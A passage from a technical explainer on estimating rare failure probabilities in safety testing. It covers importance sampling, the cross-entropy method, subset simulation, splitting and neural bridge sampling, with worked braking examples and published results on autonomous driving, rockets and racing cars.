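The relative error after N runs is √(5.68 / N), which falls to 10% at N = 568. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 600,000 times as many runs for the same error.

The same calculation works for any other centre:

| Centre of the proposal | Share of runs that crash | Runs for 10% relative error |
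|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 4 | 16% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 6 | 84% | 900 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| 10 | practically all | 120 million |

A proposal that produces more crashes does not necessarily give a better estimate. With the centre at 10, practically every run crashes, but nearly all the errors are around 10 and contribute almost nothing to p. Most of p comes from errors just above 5, which this proposal hardly ever draws. An engineer using 1,000 runs would typically estimate p at about two in a hundred billion, which is more than ten thousand times too low.

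The width of the proposal also matters. Owen warns against light-tailed proposals, whose densities fall off faster than P₀, because the weights then grow without limit and the variance of the estimate can be infinite. With a normal proposal in the braking example, the variance is infinite when the proposal's standard deviation is about 0.71 or less.

A common safeguard is the defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the runs from P₀ itself. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the braking example, this raises the number of runs needed for the same accuracy from 570 to at most about 640. The protection is limited, however, because failures that the rest of the proposal misses are still as hard to find as they are for crude Monte Carlo with a tenth of the runs.

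### Learning the proposal

In the braking example, the proposal clearly belongs near 5, but engineers don't know where a real car's failures lie. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, finds a proposal by trial and error. The engineer chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any mean, and the method searches that family for the member closest to the failure distribution.

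"Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q*(x) / Q(x)) over runs from the failure distribution. Only the average of −ln Q(x), called the cross-entropy, depends on Q. Minimising the variance would address the goal more directly, but *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) explains that this is generally hard, while minimising the cross-entropy can often be done in one line of algebra.

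The method still needs failing runs to fit to, and at the start there are none. It therefore begins with an easier threshold and tightens it in stages:

1. Draw N runs from the current proposal, which at first is P₀, and compute the safety measure f for each.
2. Set a provisional threshold so that the worst fraction ρ of the runs lies at or below it. If that is already lower than the real threshold γ, use γ.
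3. Refit the proposal to the runs at or below the provisional threshold by weighted maximum likelihood. This means choosing the parameters that maximise the sum of w(Xᵢ) × ln Q(Xᵢ) over those runs.
4. If the provisional threshold is still above γ, go back to step 1 with the new proposal.
5. Otherwise, draw fresh runs from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

For a normal proposal with a fixed standard deviation, step 3 reduces to a weighted average:

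new mean = (sum of w(Xᵢ) × Xᵢ) / (sum of w(Xᵢ))

Applied to the braking example with ρ = 0.1, and with batches large enough to ignore random error, the method takes four rounds:

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Provisional crash threshold for X | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

The final mean of 5.19 is the average error among real crashes, and a proposal with this mean needs about as many runs as one with a mean of 5. With batches of 1,000, finding the proposal takes 4,000 runs and the estimate takes another 570. The total is still about 76,000 times smaller than the number of runs crude Monte Carlo needs.

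The weights in step 3 keep the search on likely failures. Without them, the last refit would give a mean of 5.73 instead of 5.19, and more rounds would push it further towards the most extreme errors, turning the search into falsification. Step 5 uses fresh runs because the proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes a proposal fixed before sampling starts.

Kroese and colleagues demonstrate the method on a project with ten activities of random length, each averaging one unit of time, where some cannot start until others finish. They estimate the probability that the project takes at least 20 units. Five rounds of 100,000 runs each raise the provisional threshold from 7.05 to 20. A million new runs then give an estimate of 1.72 in a million, with an estimated relative error of 2%. Crude Monte Carlo with a million runs gives 3 in a million with a relative error of 60%, and would need about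 1.5 billion runs to reach a 2% error.

The fitted proposal also indicates which activities cause the delays. It raises the average duration of one activity, which lies on two of the longer routes through the project, to 4 units. The average for another activity, which lies only on the shortest route, stays at about 1.2.

### Three settings

The fraction ρ controls how far the provisional threshold moves in each round. With ρ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the threshold in the braking example jumps to 2.33 in the first round and 4.99 in the second, so the method needs one fewer round. But a batch of 1,000 then leaves only ten runs for each refit instead of 100. Kroese and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports that 0.01 to 0.2 worked well for a simulated highway.

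The batch size N has to grow as ρ shrinks, or the refit will follow random variation in the sample. Running the batches also takes most of the computing time. O'Kelly and colleagues used between 1,000 and 5,000 runs per round. Kroese and colleagues suggest that the search can usually use far fewer runs than the final estimate, for example 1,000 rather than 100,000. That advice suits problems with few inputs much better than problems with many.

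The step size limits how far each refit moves the proposal. O'Kelly and colleagues set it to 0.8, so the updated mean of a normal proposal is 80% of the newly fitted value plus 20% of the old one. In the braking example, the first round would then move the mean to 1.40 rather than 1.75. This slows the search but reduces the effect of one unlucky batch. O'Kelly and colleagues also kept the proposal whose worst runs were the most dangerous, which consistently performed better than keeping the last one.

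Their printed algorithm sets the provisional threshold to the lower of γ and the batch's cut-off, but their text requires the higher. With the lower threshold, the first refit would usually have no runs to use.

### Why weights degenerate

A run through traffic involves hundreds of random inputs. If they are independent, the weight of the run is the product of one factor per input, so small mismatches multiply.

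Suppose the braking simulator has 299 further inputs, all standard normal, none of which affects the crash. The ideal proposal leaves their distributions unchanged, but a refit to 100 runs gets each of their means wrong by about 0.1, the standard error of an average of 100 values. An error of δ in one mean multiplies the mean square weight by exp(δ²), which here is only 1.01. Across 299 inputs, the factor is exp(2.99), or about 20, and the number of runs needed rises from 570 to 13,000. If the refit uses ten runs, each mean is off by about 0.32, and the factor is around ten trillion. Crude Monte Carlo would then need far fewer runs.

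Having more inputs increases the number of runs needed only because a noisy refit then changes more inputs that did not need changing. If the proposal shifted only the error that causes the crash, 570 runs would suffice with either 300 or 3,000 inputs.

Engineers call the result weight degeneracy: a few runs carry nearly all the weight, and the rest might as well not exist. The usual measure of it is the effective sample size:

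nₑ = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

When all N weights are equal, nₑ is N. When one run dominates, nₑ is close to 1.

In one example, Owen estimates the probability that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days. His first proposal distribution made all ten tasks take four times as long on average. With 10,000 runs, the effective sample size was 4.9, and a single run had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the estimated probability was 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 1%.

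The difference comes from how many task times have their averages quadrupled. The task times follow exponential distributions, so quadrupling one average multiplies the mean square weight by 16/7, or about 2.3. Quadrupling ten averages multiplies it by about 3,900, and quadrupling four multiplies it by about 27. Dividing the number of runs in each case by the corresponding factor predicts effective sample sizes of roughly 3 and 7,300, close to what Owen observed.

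Owen's formula for the effective sample size can be misleading here because it covers all the runs, and safe runs can have enormous weights without affecting the estimate. For the good proposal in the braking example, the formula would usually give an effective sample size below five for 570 runs. Over the crashes alone, the effective sample size is about 85, which is consistent with the 10% error.

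It also reflects only the runs that the proposal drew. Owen shows a case with two inputs, either of which can cause a failure, where the cross-entropy method concentrates on one input and misses about half of p. The weights of the runs it draws look normal, so detecting this error requires other methods.

Kroese and colleagues provide a test with 80 inputs, each equal to 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, where a failure means that at least 48 inputs equal 1. The true failure probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. After five rounds of 10,000 runs, the cross-entropy method gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%. That estimated error was badly misleading, because the result was 63% too low. Still, a 30% error from the 50,000 runs of the final estimate was a warning sign, since it corresponds to only about 11 effective runs.

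One possible remedy, used in the same test, is to fit the proposal without weights. Kroese and colleagues generated failing runs with a Markov chain, a random walk that moves from one failing run to another and visits each in proportion to its density under P₀. They fitted the proposal to 10,000 of these runs and obtained 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an error of 1%. Increasing the search batches from 10,000 to 100,000 also helped considerably, but that much computation is hard to manage when each run is a full driving simulation.

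### Restricting the proposal

Degenerate weights also damage the next refit. If one run carries nearly all the weight, the fitted mean nearly equals that run's inputs and the fitted spread is almost zero, so the next batch consists of near copies of that run. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) describes how the estimated covariance matrix, which records the spread of the inputs and how they vary together, collapses to zero. For a normal proposal with 300 inputs, this matrix has 45,150 separate entries, too many for any batch of practical size to determine.

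Practitioners therefore fix most of the proposal in advance. O'Kelly and colleagues had about 500 inputs, 404 of which were weights in the neural network that drove the other cars. For these weights, they kept the covariance matrix of the base distribution and let each mean move by at most 0.01. They used Beta distributions, which have a bounded range, for the starting positions, angles and speeds, and kept both shape parameters of each between 1.5 and 7. They also worked with logarithms, because a product of several hundred densities can be too small for a computer to store.

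These limits kept the weights stable and the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably human. They also prevented the proposal from getting close to the failure distribution, so it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as crude Monte Carlo, a much smaller gain than in the braking example.

Holding the standard deviation fixed can help even with one input. The errors in real crashes of the example car have a mean of 5.19 and a standard deviation of 0.18. A cross-entropy fit of both parameters would match these values, and 0.18 is far below 0.71, the point at which the estimate's variance becomes infinite. A sample of 1,000 would typically underestimate p by only about 1%, but the usual error bars would be invalid because they assume a finite variance.

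Uribe and Papaioannou (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, report that even proposal families designed for many inputs work within the cross-entropy method only up to on the order of 100 inputs. They instead first identify a small set of combinations of inputs that drive the failure, then adapt the proposal along those alone. In the example with 299 irrelevant inputs, this would recover the original problem. It helps less when failure depends on hundreds of inputs in different ways.

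### Safe cross-entropy

*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) presents a variant that addresses two other weaknesses, slow progress towards very small probabilities and the need to guess how many separate failure regions exist. It builds on an existing refinement, the improved cross-entropy method, which uses every run instead of only the worst fraction ρ and gives more influence to runs nearer to failure. A smoothing parameter σ controls how gradually a run's influence increases as it nears failure, and σ shrinks from round to round until only failing runs count.

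The improved method's proposal distribution is a mixture of components, each concentrated around one direction and distance from the origin. An engineer has to choose the number of components beforehand. Gao and Karniadakis start with 20 and add a penalty to the refit that drives the weights of unneeded components to zero, and the algorithm then deletes those components.

Their other change gives each component a heavy-tailed partner, which produces distant runs far more often. In the first round, all runs come from the heavy-tailed part. Its share then falls along a cosine curve as σ shrinks:

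heavy-tailed share = ½ × (1 − cos(πσ / σ₀))

where σ₀ is the starting value of σ. The share is one half when σ has halved, and it is close to zero in the final round. "Safe" therefore describes the search better than the estimate. The final runs come almost entirely from the light-tailed part, so the weights have no bound like the one that a permanent defensive mixture provides.

Gao and Karniadakis compared the two methods on five problems, repeating each test 50 times. The table gives the smallest failure probability they tried for each problem. For the improved method, it uses the number of components that had the lower average error. Scatter is the standard deviation of the 50 estimates divided by their mean.

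| Problem | Average error, improved → safe | Scatter, improved → safe | Rounds, improved → safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions, 2 inputs | 3.7% → 1.5% | 12% → 9% | 7.5 → 3.3 |
| Three failure regions, 2 inputs | 24% → 8% | 7% → 15% | 3.7 → 2.2 |
| Two opposite failure regions, 2 inputs | 23% → 0.01% | 32% → 6% | 6.4 → 3.9 |
| Vibrating structure, 10 inputs | 2.8% → 0.01% | 18% → 16% | 8.1 → 5.5 |
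| Heat conduction, 10 inputs | 1.3% → 0.6% | 4.4% → 3.5% | about 3 for both |

The most consistent gain is the saving in rounds, which is between a third and somewhat more than half on four of the problems. Some of the accuracy figures look better than they are. On the vibrating structure, the estimates have a scatter of 16%, so the average of 50 is uncertain by more than 2%. The tiny error there is therefore partly luck, and the two methods are hard to tell apart. The gap between them on the problem with two opposite failure regions, where p is 8 in 100 billion, is much too large to be luck.

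With three failure regions, the improved method's runs repeatedly missed the third, so its estimates varied less but had a larger error. The safe version was still off by 8%.

A poor guess at the number of components makes the improved method much worse than the table suggests. On the problem with four failure regions, using four components instead of two gave an average error of 58% and a scatter of 100%. Automatic deletion is probably the more valuable of the two changes for an engineer who cannot plot the failure region.

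None of the five problems includes a learned component or traffic, and none has more than 20 inputs. Gao and Karniadakis accept that the heavy tail stops helping when there are many inputs. The distance of a standard normal point from the origin is close to the square root of the number of inputs, so with 300 inputs nearly all points, including failing ones, lie at a distance of 17.3, give or take about 0.7. Runs sampled much farther out have almost no weight. In that setting the proposal needs to sample in the right direction, and a heavier tail in the distance doesn't help with that.

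Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, address systems with both many inputs and several failure modes. They refine a set of proposals together and use staged thresholds from subset simulation, a method that reaches rare failures without fitting a proposal.

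## Splitting, subset simulation and bridge sampling

Ten heads in a row have a probability of one in 1,024, which is one half multiplied by itself ten times. A rare failure can be broken up in the same way. Engineers place a ladder of thresholds γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γₘ between ordinary runs and failure, with the real failure threshold γ as the last. A failing run lies below every threshold on the ladder, so

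p = P₀(f ≤ γ₁) × P₀(f ≤ γ₂ | f ≤ γ₁) × … × P₀(f ≤ γ | f ≤ γₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the share of runs at or below one threshold that are also at or below the next. A share of 0.1 takes few runs to measure, but runs already at or below a threshold are hard to obtain. Drawing from the base distribution and discarding runs above the threshold would take as many runs as crude Monte Carlo. Subset simulation instead generates new runs by altering the inputs of dangerous ones, while splitting copies dangerous runs partway through and continues the copies differently.

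### Subset simulation

With 1,000 runs per level and a level probability of 0.1, the procedure that Zuev (2015) describes in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the base distribution and compute f for each.
2. Sort them by f and set the threshold halfway between the 100th and 101st most dangerous, so that exactly 10% lie below it.
3. Keep those 100 runs as seeds. Extend each into a chain of ten runs, all at or below the threshold, which brings the total back to 1,000.
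4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the runs are real failures.
5. Multiply the share of failures in the last batch by 0.1 for every threshold set along the way.

Step 3 relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each new run by randomly changing the previous one. Zuev assumes that the inputs have first been converted to independent standard normal variables. For each input, the algorithm proposes a random change and accepts it with probability

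min(1, density of the new value / density of the old value)

It then simulates the run with these inputs. It adds this run to the chain if f is at or below the current threshold, and otherwise adds the previous run again. Over many steps, the chain visits each run below the threshold in proportion to its density under P₀.

In the braking example, the first threshold corresponds to an error of 1.28. Suppose a seed has an error of 1.5 and the algorithm proposes 1.9. The density at 1.9 is 51% of the density at 1.5, so the algorithm accepts the change 51% of the time. A proposed 1.1 passes the density test because smaller errors are more common, but it is below the threshold, so the chain stays at 1.5.

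The Markov chains in subset simulation produce usable samples without the usual warm-up period because, as *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) points out, the seeds already follow the right distribution.

Accepting or rejecting each input's change separately matters when there are many inputs. The original Metropolis algorithm changes all the inputs together and accepts or rejects the whole set. With 300 standard normal inputs and changes of standard deviation 1, the density almost always falls so far that the set is rejected and the chain repeats its current sample. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) attributes the original algorithm's failure in high dimensions to the resulting correlation between samples. When the same changes are tested one at a time, about 70% are accepted. Subset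 simulation also does not multiply likelihood ratios over hundreds of inputs, so it avoids the degenerate weights that can occur in importance sampling.

### The braking example with 6,400 runs

With large enough batches, the thresholds fall at errors of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. An error of at least 4.75 has a probability of one in a million, and 28.7% of such errors are also at least 5:

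p = 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷

The first batch takes 1,000 runs and each of the six later batches takes 900 new ones, for a total of 6,400. If the samples were independent, the squared relative error would be the sum of (1 − pₖ) / (1,000 pₖ) over the seven factors pₖ. The six factors of 0.1 contribute 0.009 each and the last factor contributes 0.0025, for a sum of 0.0565, so the relative error would be about 24%. Crude Monte Carlo would need 62 million runs for the same precision.

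Choosing the level probability involves a trade-off, because widely spaced thresholds make each step a rare-event problem and closely spaced ones require many levels. The number of runs per level stays at 1,000 in the table, and samples are again assumed to be independent. For the last column, the batch size is increased until the relative error is 10%.

| Level probability | Thresholds before the last | Runs | Relative error | Runs for 10% error |
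|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 3,970 | 55% | 119,000 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 6,400 | 24% | 36,000 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 9,400 | 17% | 27,000 |
| 0.9 | 142 | 15,200 | 13% | 24,000 |

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the level probability. A higher value saves little and requires more levels. The levels have to run one after another, so using 142 of them leaves a large computer mostly idle.

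The cross-entropy method needed about 4,600 runs for a 10% error in this example, including the search for a proposal. Subset simulation is therefore slower here, but it does not require choosing a family of proposal distributions that can approximate the failure distribution.

### Why correlation makes it worse

The runs in a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent runs. At the last level of the braking example, only about 15% of the steps move the chain when the proposed changes have a standard deviation of 1. Smaller changes are accepted more often but leave the new run close to the old one.

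If neighbouring runs in a chain have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, a chain of ten is equivalent to about four independent runs, and the relative error rises from 24% to 36%. If the chains never moved, each later batch would be equivalent to only its 100 seeds, and the error would be about 70%. The error depends strongly on how nearly independent the samples are, and *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) gives this as the reason for the many newer versions of the sampler.

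Errors at different levels are also correlated, because the samples that survive one level seed the next. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) derives the approximate error formula with these correlations included. If δₖ is the relative error of factor k and rⱼₖ is the correlation between factors j and k, the squared relative error of the whole estimate is the sum of δⱼ × δₖ × rⱼₖ over all j and k. If the levels were perfectly correlated, the relative error in the braking example would be the sum of the seven levels' errors, or 62%.

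A standard error alone can also give a misleading interval. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a common two-input test problem and found the estimates strongly skewed but their logarithms close to normal. With a relative error of 62%, the usual 95% interval would extend below zero. An interval calculated from the logarithms stays above zero, but it requires repeated runs of the whole method or a trustworthy error formula.

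### Splitting runs in time

Many failures develop over time, so splitting can restart simulations from states that are already closer to failure. For example, when a simulated car comes within 5 metres of another, the simulator saves the state and runs several copies from it, each with new random disturbances. Some of these come within 3 metres, and the simulator copies them in the same way. As in subset simulation, multiplying the shares of runs that reach each successive threshold gives p.

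*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) lists two requirements for the simulator. It must be able to stop a run and resume it from its saved state, and each resumed run needs fresh randomness that is independent of the other copies. For a car with learned components, the saved state includes both the positions on the road and the software's memory, such as its current estimates of where other vehicles are. If the simulator cannot restore all of this, the run will continue from a slightly different situation and the estimate will be wrong.

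In fixed-level splitting, the engineer chooses the thresholds beforehand. Adaptive multilevel splitting sets them from the runs, typically by discarding the safest fixed share of runs at each stage and replacing them with copies of the rest. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), a study of atmospheric flow, credits the adaptive form to Cérou and Guyader in 2007 and describes it as more robust than the older versions. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as the same method. Both are forms of sequential Monte Carlo, in which a population of samples moves through a series of distributions.

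López and Azarbahram use fixed levels because the levels can then have a practical meaning. They simulate a wireless network for 60 seconds in steps of 50 milliseconds. The network fails if its delay goes above 100 milliseconds and stays there for 5 seconds. With lower values more dangerous, their measure of progress is

f = 2 − min(delay / 100 ms, 1) − (time above the limit) / 5 s

The thresholds 1.9, 1, 0.5 and 0 mark the first signs of delay, the start of a serious delay, halfway to the deadline, and failure. The formula needs its second part because a measure based on delay alone would not distinguish a network that has just crossed the limit from one that has been above it for four seconds.

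With a budget of five million time steps, crude Monte Carlo can complete about 4,167 runs, so its smallest possible nonzero estimate is 2.4 in 10,000. Splitting did clearly better for failures rarer than about one in 1,000. López and Azarbahram calculate that splitting could in principle estimate probabilities as low as one in 100 million, since each of the four levels uses at least 100 attempts. But this assumes one success in 100 attempts at every level, which would give a relative error of about 200%.

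Their algorithm continues at each level until it has at least 20 successes or the budget runs out. Stopping on a success makes the estimated share of successes too high by about (1 − pₖ)/20 of its value. Over four levels with probabilities of 0.1, this compounds to an overestimate of about 19%, with a relative error of more than 40%. Both shrink as the required number of successes grows.

López and Azarbahram also replaced the simulator with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise in steps. The model generates the next 16 delay values from the last 64, so it can restart from any saved history. They trained it on windows from 20,000 simulated runs, with extra weight on those near failure. The failure probabilities it gave stayed close to the original simulator's across the traffic loads they tested. The approach is promising for systems with plenty of data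 and no exact simulator. But for failures much rarer than one in 20,000, the training runs probably contain no complete example, so the result depends on the network joining shorter stages together correctly.

### Splitting on traffic rules

In their 2024 paper, Innes and Ramamoorthy combined adaptive splitting with signal temporal logic, using the robustness score of a traffic rule as f. To copy a run at the right moment, the method needs the score at every time step, so they store intermediate results to avoid recomputing it from the start each time. For a rule of the form "always keep a safe distance", the score so far is the lowest value yet seen, and each new step requires only one comparison.

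At each stage, their algorithm discards the K safest of N runs. It replaces each with a copy of a surviving run up to the moment that run's score first fell below the new threshold, then simulates the rest of the run afresh. If the score is a running minimum, it can't rise, so every copy stays below the threshold. All four rules in their experiment have scores of this kind, but a rule that something must "eventually" happen does not, because a late success can raise its score.

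They tested a complete driving system in a four-second highway scenario. The car starts at 20 metres per second, finds a stationary obstacle in its lane and has to change lanes while two other vehicles merge. Only the errors of a laser-based obstacle detector are random. They used N = 250 and K = 25 and repeated each estimate five times. The reference values come from 100,000 ordinary simulations.

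| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Crude Monte Carlo, 250 runs | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% | 0.0007% |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0 | practically 0 |
| Preserve traffic flow | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0 | practically 0 |
| Don't pass faster traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0 | 0 |

In full, the last rule forbids driving faster than the traffic to the left, with exceptions for slow traffic and access lanes.

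Splitting was far more accurate than the cross-entropy method, which used a neural network as its proposal. On the traffic-flow rule, the proposal produced more and more failures while the estimated probability fell, which suggests that it had narrowed to a small set of very unlikely failures. On the last rule, the cross-entropy method stopped making progress after about six rounds and never found a failure.

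The comparison with crude Monte Carlo is less convincing. Reaching a probability of 0.91% by discarding 10% of the runs at each stage takes about 44 stages, or roughly 1,100 partial runs after the first 250. Crude Monte Carlo with 1,350 full runs would have a relative error of about 29%, while the reported spread of the splitting estimates for that rule is 70% of their average. Partial runs take less computation than full ones, but failures this common hardly need a rare-event method. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations makes efficiency harder to compare.

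Only the last rule involves a rare failure, and there the average estimate is seven times the reference, which is based on only about five failures. The spread of the splitting estimates is also five times their average, so a single high repetition may account for nearly all of it. The results show that splitting can handle a full driving system where a learned proposal fails, but not that it measures very rare violations accurately.

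### Neural bridge sampling

A hard threshold treats a run just above it as worthless and gives no indication of which way to move. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the thresholds with a soft barrier:

ρₖ(x) = P₀(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(f(x) − γ, 0))

Failing runs keep their original density, and safe runs lose more density the farther they are from failure. The resulting distribution equals the base distribution when β = 0 and approaches the failure distribution as β grows.

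In the braking example, where f = 5 − X, the barrier turns the standard normal curve into a normal curve centred at β for errors below 5. Raising β therefore moves the runs steadily towards a crash, and at β = 10 exactly half of them crash.

The density ρₖ doesn't integrate to one. Its integral is the normalising constant Zₖ, with Z₀ = 1. Failing runs have the same density in ρₖ as in P₀, so they make up a share p / Zₖ of the distribution. After the last stage K,

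p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_K₋₁) × (share of runs that fail at stage K)

At each stage, the algorithm chooses β so that the next ratio, roughly estimated from the current runs, is about 0.3. It then copies runs in proportion to ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ and moves the copies with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a run as a ball on a surface that is lower where the density is higher. It gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for a short time, and then accepts or rejects the new position. The slope of the surface comes partly from P₀ and partly from the gradient of f, which shows how a small change in each disturbance would affect safety. As β increases, the part that slopes towards failure gets more weight. The ball's motion preserves volume, so the method doesn't need the correction that simply moving runs downhill would require. Moving them that way would bunch them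 together and distort their probabilities, and correcting the distortion would require second derivatives of f.

The runs at two neighbouring stages then give the ratio of their normalising constants through a bridge, a density that overlaps with both. Sinha and colleagues use √(ρₖ₋₁ρₖ), which leads to

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over runs from stage k−1) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over runs from stage k)

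The accuracy depends on the overlap G, the integral of the square root of the product of the two normalised densities. G is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. The squared relative error of one ratio is about (2/N) × (1/G² − 1). For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and N = 1,000, the relative error is 2.4% when the centres are 1 apart, 13% when they are 3 apart and about 100% when they are 5 apart.

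More stages would increase the overlap but require more simulations. The "neural" part of the method, a normalising flow, increases the overlap without adding stages. The flow is a neural network that computes a reversible transformation, which reshapes the runs at each stage to resemble a standard normal distribution. Reversible transformations leave the normalising constants unchanged, as long as the formula accounts for how much they stretch or compress space. If the flows were perfect, the stages would overlap completely and the bridge error would vanish. The flows also make Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more efficient, because it moves poorly through narrow, curved regions.

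With N runs, K stages and T Hamiltonian steps per stage, the method needs N(1 + KT) + 2KN simulations, or 111,000 when N = 1,000, T = 8 and K = 11. Sinha and colleagues prove that the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy grows as the square of log p, compared with 1/p for crude Monte Carlo. They assume large batches and chains that mix well, but an engineer cannot take good mixing for granted with an unfamiliar system.

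### Tests on a mountain car, rockets and racing cars

Sinha and colleagues compared four methods and repeated every test ten times. On each problem, all four methods used the same number of simulations, between 71,000 and 111,000. "Bridge only" is their method without the normalising flows. The table gives each method's root-mean-square relative error.

| Problem | p | Crude Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Bridge only | Neural bridge |
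|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing car, attention model | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing car, world model | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

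The mountain car is a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. A formal proof showed that its neural network controller would perform well from any starting position within a certain range, as long as the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller failed 16 times in a million.

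On this problem, adaptive splitting and the bridge without flows had larger errors than crude Monte Carlo. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the thin, irregular failure region, which the chains explore poorly. But luck also made crude Monte Carlo's error smaller than expected. With about 1.6 expected failures in 101,000 runs, its relative error should be near 79%. The other two methods were therefore probably no worse than crude Monte Carlo, but they were not accurate enough to justify their added complexity.

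The rocket problem has 100 random inputs, which describe gusts of wind during a 20-second landing. A rocket fails if it lands more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. Rocket 1's correction thrusters have up to 15% of the main engine's thrust and Rocket 2's have up to 10%, which makes Rocket 1 a tenth as likely to fail. Neither rocket meets the target of one failure in 100,000. For Rocket 1, only neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that it misses the target.

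Neural networks steer the racing cars using images. The two cars' average scores are almost the same, 903 and 899, but the attention model fails badly about 2.6 times as often as the world model. The simulator draws images and provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues calculated gradients from a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to earlier runs. Even two million reference runs produced too few failures to determine the true probabilities precisely, so the errors for the two cars, in the last two rows, include random variation but not any systematic error.

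Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on all six problems. Adaptive splitting's squared error was two to three times as large on the rockets and roughly five to seven times as large on the racing cars. Neural bridge sampling could therefore reach the same accuracy with fewer simulations, but the comparison counts an evaluation of f and its gradient as one simulation. If computing the gradient doubles the computation per run, much of the advantage on the rockets disappears. Most of the gain seems to come from the flows, since the version without them did worse than adaptive splitting on two of the problems.

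### Where these methods fail

All methods in this family follow the safety measure, and a badly shaped measure leads them away from the most likely failures. Breitung constructed an example with two standard normal inputs, in which the system fails when the first input exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first kind of failure is about 110 times as likely as the second. But the safety measure falls slowly as the first input increases to 3.5 and quickly after that, whereas it falls quickly as the second input increases to 2 and slowly after that.

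In Breitung's test, the samples moved in the direction of the second input, because fewer than one in 100 of the most dangerous 1% of runs lie in the direction of the likelier failure. He used 500 samples per level and kept 50 seeds, so on average about half a seed would lie in that direction, and often none would. A search that loses this direction estimates the failure probability at about 2.87 in ten million, when the true value is 3.2 in 100,000. The independent-sample formula would put the relative error at about 34%, because each level looks normal on its own. If the safety measure had been the smaller of 4 minus the first input and 5 minus the second, the samples would have moved toward the likelier failure.

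Once the runs in one failure mode have died out, the chains seldom find it again, because they move in small steps and cannot enter the safe region between two modes, where every run lies above the threshold. Splitting has a similar weakness, since all the later runs descend from a few early survivors. The study of atmospheric flow describes splitting as unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions. If a failure mode survives in only one repetition out of 20, though, most estimates will be far too low and an occasional one far too high. It helps to use larger batches, repeat runs from independent starting samples, or combine subset simulation with importance sampling, as Helal and Elvira do.

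Discrete decisions in the simulator cause a different problem, because they can give many runs the same score, and no threshold can separate those runs. A detector either finds a pedestrian or misses one, and a planner either changes lanes or stays put, so a tiny change in X can make f jump or leave it exactly the same. In the worst case, which Innes and Ramamoorthy call extinction, all the runs are equally dangerous and none remains to copy. On their rarest rule, this happened unacceptably often when K was very small or very large.

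Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can handle isolated kinks in f, because its acceptance test corrects the errors they cause, and Sinha and colleagues assume that f has no worse irregularities. Gradients don't help at a jump, however. If f is flat on both sides, its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the sampler has no direction to follow. Splitting also has no advantage when a failure comes from one sudden event, such as a sensor that cuts out once in a million runs, because there are no intermediate stages and reaching the first threshold is as rare as the failure itself.

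## Learned samplers for sequences of disturbances

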